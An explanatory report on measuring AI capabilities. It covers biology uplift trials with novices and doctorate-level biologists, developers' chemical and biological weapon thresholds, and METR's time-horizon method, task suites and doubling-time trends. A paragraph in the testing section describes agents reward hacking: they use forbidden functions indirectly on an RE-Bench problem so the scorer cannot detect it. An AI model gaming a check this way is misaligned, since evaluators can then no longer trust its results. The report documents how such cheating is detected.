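Anthropic later ran trials with trained biologists. People with doctorate-level training who used Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did about twice as well on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with the same level of training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

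The table sets these trials side by side, together with an older OpenAI trial of GPT-4. All the comparison groups could use the internet.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome measured | Result with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | 10 novices | A multi-day laboratory task | Somewhat better, not significant |
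| Zhang and colleagues, mid-2025 models | 57 novices | Accuracy on eight computer-based benchmarks | About 17% against 5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Graded written plan | Notable uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Doctorate-level biologists | Written virology task | 1.97 times as good |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 doctorate-level biologists | Graded written plan | 64% against 37% of marks |
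| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for the biologists, 0.25 for the students, neither significant |

The clear gains all come from written or computer-based work, and some come from companies testing their own products. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank a ratio of 1.97 in one trial against 3.4 in another.

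### Why experts and novices may gain differently

Experts may gain more from a model than novices do, even though novices have more to learn, because an expert can ask a more precise question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out good advice correctly. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the novices in their study gained so little when other projects report that AI has sped up trained researchers.

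Checking a model's advice can make an experiment much more likely to succeed. Suppose an experiment has ten steps and the model's advice is right 80% of the time at each. A novice who follows all of it gets every step right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An expert who catches and corrects half of the errors gets each step right 90% of the time and all ten right about 35% of the time, about three times as often as the novice. But the expert might have succeeded without the model, so the higher success rate does not necessarily mean that the model helped the expert more.

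There is little direct evidence on this. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but chance could explain both gains. In a demonstration by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 proposed changes to a common method for copying DNA, specialists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose the next round. The model came up with a new way to make the method more efficient. This suggests that a model can contribute to laboratory work when skilled people do the physical part, but the demonstration did not measure how much faster those people work with AI.

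### What developers conclude from their tests

Developers use biology tests mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need for a new kind of weapon.

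In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It had reached the same conclusion earlier that month about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. The general public gets Fable 5.1, whose added safeguards block certain biology tasks, so members of the public may get less help than the model can give.

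Anthropic ran automated tests on Mythos 5.1, but its conclusion depended heavily on experts who tried the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Few people took part, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

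OpenAI also restricts access to its specialised biology models. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners at trusted organisations can use the model.

The CB-1 threshold is a precaution against the worst plausible case, so a model can reach it even if a typical novice using the model would not succeed in a laboratory. It makes sense for a company to act before it has proof. METR (2026), written by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to build. An economist estimating average productivity needs to know how much ordinary users gain, which a safety threshold does not measure.

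### Do tests overstate ability, or are the trials out of date?

One explanation for the gap is that tests exaggerate how useful models are in practice, and the two large novice trials support it. Both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why novices gained much more at the computer than in the laboratory. The comparison is limited because the tasks were different and the laboratory trial could easily have missed a moderate gain. Still, o3 had outscored almost all the experts on the written virology test, and novices with access to it were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those without.

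The other explanation is that the trials lag behind the models. Active Site collected its data in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. By late 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, newer models should help more. In the invented ten-step experiment, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% would raise the novice's chance of getting all ten right from 11% to 60%. The real gain would be smaller wherever people fail because of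 poor technique, so more accurate advice does not guarantee better laboratory results.

Current models also have trouble choosing the next step in a research project, a part of laboratory work that requires no manual skill. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, tested agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. For each decision, an agent received the records that existed when the decision was made and chose the next step. The testers scored its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

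The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they seem to have trouble knowing when to use it. The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model solved easily. A good scientist might also lose marks for choosing a different experiment from the laboratory's.

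Forecasters do not expect newer models to change the trial's result much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it is for a beginner.

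After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Their first forecasts had been too optimistic. They may now have overcorrected, because Parry and colleagues note that AI has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

A new laboratory trial would be more informative than another forecast, but nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and starting pilots with experts now. Trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult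 to define when the research is new. They would also be more relevant to the economy, because drug companies employ trained scientists, and no published trial has measured how much AI helps such people in the laboratory.

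## How is the length of task a model can complete measured?

A laboratory trial takes months, partly because its speed depends on living cells. Testing a software agent is much quicker because the agent works inside a computer and a program scores the result. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per model. Timing people on the same tasks takes longer, but METR can reuse those times for every new model.

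### Three sources of tasks

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are one-step actions that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files contains commands for the computer to run. METR wrote them because early models like GPT-2 failed at almost anything longer. The writers did not see how any model performed while they worked, so they could not tailor the questions to the models.

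Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a METR collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute to 30 hours. Each has written instructions, starting files and a scoring program. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each take about eight hours. In one, part of a language model is scrambled, and the test-taker has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

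One task that takes people 56 minutes is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another. The test-taker has to infer the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a slow program that tests trading decisions against past data, so that they run on a graphics chip. The goal is to make the program 30 times as fast without losing any of its functions.

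In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

### How METR times people

METR calls the people it pays to do the tasks *baseliners*. Most are contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than other baseliners.

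METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and a third needs eight. The ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours, so a single slow person has less influence. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts the models' performance better than the ordinary average does.

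Leaving out failed attempts matters because people failed often. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early. But people who would have needed a long time are more likely to give up, so the remaining times probably make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of factors like boredom and the payment scheme.

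Two of the sources need a different method. For the one-step actions, METR timed its own staff with a special web page, since the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. On RE-Bench, everyone works for eight hours and tries to score as high as possible. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

When baseliners have failed a task or none has tried it, METR's researchers estimate how long it would take a person. Most of the long tasks have estimated times. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The much longer tasks in the November 2026 update also have estimated times, according to Newsroom America.

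Task lengths are rough, whether they come from timed attempts or from estimates. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculates that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore be a two-hour task.

### How METR tests an agent

METR's staff first choose and adjust the software that turns the model into an agent. They do this on a small separate set of tasks, so that the model does not fail the real test for trivial reasons. The agent then attempts each task in the main suite six times, starting afresh each time, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. (Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts.)

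An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one RE-Bench problem, for example, agents must build a language model without using certain standard functions. Kwa and colleagues found that agents sometimes used the forbidden functions indirectly, which the scoring program could not detect, though this did not meaningfully change the study's results. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review each attempt and decide whether to change its score.

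METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks in the suite are similar, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its group. Four crossword tasks would each count half, so together they would count as much as two unrelated tasks.

### The formula, with GPT-5 as an example

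METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as the human time grows:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. log2(h / t) is the number of times t must double to reach h. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, h / t is 1, its logarithm is 0 and p is one half. For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

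METR's first results for GPT-5, from August 2025, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The human time has to double 2.454 times to get from 25 minutes to 137. So β is 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.565. (METR's own version of the formula uses natural logarithms, which makes the slope about 0.815 but gives the same curve.)

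For the eight-hour trading task, log2(137 / 480) is about −1.81. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.02, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(1.02)), or about 26%. For the 56-minute conversion task, it is 67%. These are averages for tasks of those lengths, and GPT-5's actual results on the two tasks may be quite different. Each doubling of the time a human needs multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The agent therefore fails some tasks much shorter than two hours and completes some much longer ones.

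METR estimates its uncertainty by repeating the fit many times on random samples of the task groups, tasks and attempts. For GPT-5, this gave a range of 68 to 281 minutes. The larger task suite of January 2026 raised the central estimate to 214 minutes, so the 26% figure applies to the original fit.

The method depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that human time explained roughly four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to exceptions, including simple spatial puzzles that people find easier than models do and tasks that would take people extremely long but that AI can do quickly. The formula also treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption in *On the estimation and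 validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

### Why the horizon shrinks at higher success rates

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, its 80% horizon is about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, or 25 minutes instead of 137. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A steeper curve would narrow the gap. With a slope of 2, for example, the 80% horizon would be only about 1.6 times shorter.

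The gap can also be much wider. Claude Opus 4.5's first results were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, so its slope is only about 0.41. The first two rows of the table come from METR's fits and the other two from the formula.

| Predicted success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
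|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, is twice GPT-5's. Their 80% horizons are almost the same, so a company that needs dependable results might notice little difference between the two models.

The bottom row shows why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. A small difference in slope accounts for almost all of the newer model's apparent fourfold disadvantage at simple work. METR also has little data to check this result, because most of the one-step actions take people two to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-5's calculated 29 seconds falls between these ranges.

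METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. It would also require almost perfect scoring. If the scoring program wrongly rejected every answer to one task in 50, an agent that never made a mistake would score 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

### What the number does not mean

Time horizons are measured in the hours a human would need for a task. Agents usually need fewer, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent can run for a day without having a day-long horizon, such as when it keeps repeating a mistake. Agents averaged 6.8 hours per attempt at a BixBench3 study, but this is running time, so it is not comparable with METR's figures.

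An agent with a two-hour horizon may have much more or less than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the 26% chance on an eight-hour task applied independently to each attempt, someone who let the agent try four times would get at least one success about 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some tasks are beyond the agent however often it tries.

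Horizons outside software can be far shorter. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour software horizon would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual tasks. Even within programming, the effort a task takes a person does not always predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success on them, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR (2026) could not explain this result.

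The human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues had contractors work on a few real problems in METR's code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. One problem, an error about a missing file, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would correspond to 8 to 27 minutes for someone who already knew the project. That range is only a rough guide because the comparison covers few problems.

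Some of the contractors' extra time has little to do with programming. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Finally, many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. At the accounting software firm, checking the format of 1,000 invoices might take a clerk a week, but each invoice is a task of a few minutes. Finding out why the program sometimes calculates the wrong tax could also take a week, and that would be one long task if each correction exposed another fault. Extra programmers would help less, because nobody could look for the next fault until someone had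 corrected the last one.

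## How fast has task length grown?

To find a trend, METR plots models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the *doubling time*, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. METR fits the line only to models that set a record when they came out, so each line is based on few points. METR's January 2026 estimates cover 14 models, 11 of which set records.

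The table shows the record from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. An asterisk marks a value that is not comparable with the others in its column.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 s* | – | under 1 s* | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 37 s | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | – | January 2026 |
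| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | 25 min* | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | 27 min* | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h | just over 1 h | January 2026, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | about 16 h* | – | – | January 2026, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week* | – | – | November 2026 |

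METR did not re-test GPT-2 on the larger suite of January 2026, so its figure comes from the original suite, as do the 80% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The Mythos figure appears in Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so Mythos's true horizon could be much longer. Faisal took the Astra figure from The Information's reporting, and it is based on a different set of tasks.

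The 50% horizons for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For example, the correction lowered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models with confidence. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but a true horizon of eight hours is within both intervals. Over longer periods, the growth is far larger than the uncertainty. The central estimate grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, task length grew 43-fold, doubling every six and a half months.

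The 80% horizon grew about 100-fold over the same 35 months, doubling every 5.2 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 4.6 months. METR describes the two trends as very similar. The difference may come from how METR fits its curves, because other reasonable fits raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon were twice as long, both horizons would have grown at the same rate.

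METR's chart also omits some recent models. In September 2026, its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among those without a published horizon, and METR cautions against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Omitting a model that would have set a record can change the slope of the trend line, especially if the model falls near the end of the line, where a single model has the most influence.

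### Why the stated doubling time fell

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that task length was doubling about every seven months. They also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, possibly a doubling every four months, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Some press accounts, including Newsroom America's, now give the faster pace as the main result of the original chart.

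In January 2026, METR published three estimates of how quickly task length doubles: every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimates differ mainly because they measure growth from different starting dates.

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, task length grew from two seconds to 3.5 minutes, which is 6.7 doublings in 49 months, or about one every seven months. Growth almost stopped for the next 14 months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about five minutes on the January suite. Over the following 18 months, the record rose to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, which is six doublings, or one every three months.

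A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore begins near the end of a flat stretch and covers almost only the rapid growth that followed. A line that starts in 2023 includes the flat stretch, so it shows slower growth. The 89-day figure is a fair description of 2024 and 2025, but it covers a short period and few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. The interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

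The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR moved to the larger January suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper. Growth from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 implies a doubling every 5.6 months on the original suite and every 4.9 months on the January suite. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

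In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. The table shows each estimate as growth per year, calculated as 2^(12 / D), where D is the doubling time in months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
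| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 suite, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold (5–11) |
| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 suite, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) | 10-fold (5–52) |

Small differences in doubling time have large effects because growth compounds. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so threefold growth in a year would become ninefold. The November interval covers yearly growth from fivefold to fiftyfold, though it looks narrow when expressed in months.

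The November estimate is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days, somewhat slower than January's 89 days. The interval runs from 64 to 149 days and includes the January estimate, so the update is not evidence that growth slowed or sped up during 2026. The original estimate of seven months is well outside the interval, so the update does count against it.

GPT-5 and Astra allow a rough check on these rates. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, and Astra came out 13 months later. Astra's horizon would be about 13 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 29 hours with a 131-day doubling time, 44 hours at the November rate, and 78 hours with an 89-day doubling time. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's reported result is closest to the November rate.

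This check is weak, though, because Astra is in the update that produced the 3.6-month estimate, so we should expect some agreement. GPT-5's interval also runs from about two to eight hours, and even the 131-day rate would give 65 hours when starting from eight.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR needed a new suite because the best models had begun to succeed at most tasks in the old one. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report. Even the January suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours.

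Suppose an agent has a true 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did. The logistic formula predicts that it would complete 79% of eight-hour tasks and 56% of 30-hour tasks. The agent would then succeed more often than it fails at every task length in the January suite. METR would have to extend the curve past its longest task to find the 50% point, and a few lucky or unlucky results on the longest tasks would change the estimate by many hours.

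METR uses estimated human times for the much longer tasks it added in November, probably because timing people would cost too much. If about half of the attempts succeeded, as on the original HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful times for a 40-hour task, or up to 240 hours of skilled work.

Estimates cost less than timing people on the tasks, but they are less accurate. If the factor-of-four margin on METR's earlier estimates also holds for the new tasks, a task estimated at 40 hours could take anywhere from ten hours to a month of full-time work. Across many tasks, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but not if the estimators tend to guess too high or too low.

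At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon would be about seven to ten hours if the usual four- to sixfold gap holds, much shorter than a work week. For Opus 4.6 the gap was more than elevenfold, and at that ratio Astra's horizon would be about three and a half hours. A manager who can tolerate one failure in five would therefore give the agent tasks that take a newcomer between half a day and a little over a day.

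### Did other measures speed up too?

If the faster growth came only from METR's choice of tasks, other measures should show no change in pace. An April 2026 study by Epoch AI tested this on four series: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then measured how well each curve predicted the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the points, because a flexible curve can closely fit noise in past data and still predict badly.

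On every series except WeirdML, two straight lines predicted best overall, one for *reasoning models* and one for all other models. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The full version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was released in December 2024 and had a horizon of about 40 minutes, according to Lee. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

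A forecast of task length depends on whether past growth included a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose task length doubles every six months, and a new training method suddenly quadruples it. Over two years that include the jump, there are four ordinary doublings and two from the jump, which looks like a doubling every four months. But task length would still double only every six months afterwards, so a forecast based on the four-month pace would soon be much too high. Epoch AI's results suggest that task length jumped and that its growth rate also rose.

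Epoch AI could not determine the new rate exactly, because several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines. The cause is also uncertain. Over the same few months, developers began using more computation for each answer and much more reinforcement learning, and their models began to write out their reasoning. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the faster progress elsewhere depends partly on what developers choose to train for. But WeirdML had only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

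The Epoch Capabilities Index can be roughly compared with task length. GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about 14 months earlier. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 20 points make four doublings, or one every three and a half months. That is close to METR's November estimate, but the rule comes from METR's data, so the index is not a fully independent check. The index also has no natural unit, so an employer can't tell how many hours a five-point gain would save without converting it into tasks.

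Kwa and colleagues found even faster growth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, where task length doubled in under three months. People who did not do the tasks estimated how long each would take a human. If they underestimated the time for the easiest problems or overestimated it for the hardest, the growth would look faster than it was. METR has found similar exponential growth in fields outside its main suite.

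Reinforcement learning may also explain why the faster pace could be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that task length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since then. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. A developer that spends 1% of its computing budget on this training can increase the amount tenfold without a larger budget, but one that spends 50% can at most double it. The November estimate is also about tenfold a year, so METR's data do not yet show the predicted slowdown.

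Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a further speed-up since late 2025. The 1.9-fold increase mentioned earlier compares the company's pace of progress since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae reports that METR considers any increase from 1.3-fold to 3-fold plausible given other uncertainties, and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow starting period would make the later speed-up look larger, as the flat stretch after GPT-4 does for task length.

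METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the increase. It attributes about 80% of the increase to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but calls that share very uncertain. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

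If task length followed Anthropic's index exactly, a 1.9-fold increase in pace would cut a four-month doubling time to about 2.1 months. METR's November estimate for public models is 3.6 months. The two figures need not conflict, because the Anthropic assessment included unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the increase, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7-fold, and METR says its figure is higher because it had data on those newer models.

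## How far can the measurement and its trend line be trusted?

METR can misjudge how long a task a model can complete, and it can also fit the wrong trend line to correct measurements. Measurement errors do not always change the trend's growth rate. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every true horizon would be half the published one, but the doubling time would stay the same. The chart would show models reaching each horizon one doubling time, or about four months, too early. Errors distort the trend when they differ between short and long tasks, or between old and new models.

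### Few long tasks, timed by few people

METR's suite has few tasks at the length where the best models begin to fail, so its estimates for those models are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no improvement on METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out three months earlier, and the high end would mean that task length had doubled more than three times in those three months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent speed-up of the previous few months might be a statistical artifact.

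Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to do the work. Changes to the suite also make old and new results harder to compare. METR (2026) switched testing software when it enlarged the suite that January, so the new tasks may not explain all the changes in its estimates.

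Witkin objects to METR's choice of baseliners. METR recruited 140 engineers for the HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that so few people from one social circle cannot represent software engineers. He also points out that METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more.

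METR's bonuses partly answer the objection about pay. Suppose a task takes people four hours on average and the rate is $75 an hour. An engineer who finishes first, in three hours, earns $225 in wages, $150 for succeeding and $300 for being the fastest, or $675 in total. One who succeeds in five hours earns $525. But someone with no chance of being the fastest still gains $75 from every extra hour, so only people who might finish first have a strong reason to hurry.

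The small sample is a bigger problem for individual horizons than for the long-run trend. In its note on limitations, METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that other reasonable ways of calculating human times could change horizons by more than 25%. But the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks fourfold relative to the shortest, two of those doublings would not be real, and a measured doubling time of seven months should have been a little over eight.

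The same error would matter much more for recent growth. The record doubled six times in the 18 months before Opus 4.5. Without two of those doublings, the doubling time over that period would be four and a half months instead of three. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility, because most of the long tasks have no timed attempts. The evidence for exponential growth since 2019 is therefore stronger than the evidence that growth sped up in 2025.

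Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers in training. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original study, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. METR counts about 15% of the tasks in its January suite as public. When it recalculated the horizons without them, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

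Almost all of that drop came from the RE-Bench research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of problem. The check does not fully answer Witkin, because he counts more tasks as exposed than METR removed.

### How the choice of curve changes the result

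In March 2026, METR corrected the way it fitted its curves. The original calculation penalized the square of each curve's slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at an even longer task length. Removing the penalty therefore lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and it generally raised 80% horizons. The largest reductions in 50% horizons were about 20%, which equals a third of a doubling, or five weeks of growth at the November 2026 pace.

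A few careless failures on very short tasks still flatten the whole corrected curve, because it predicts almost certain success on them. To show this, METR altered Opus 4.6's record to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

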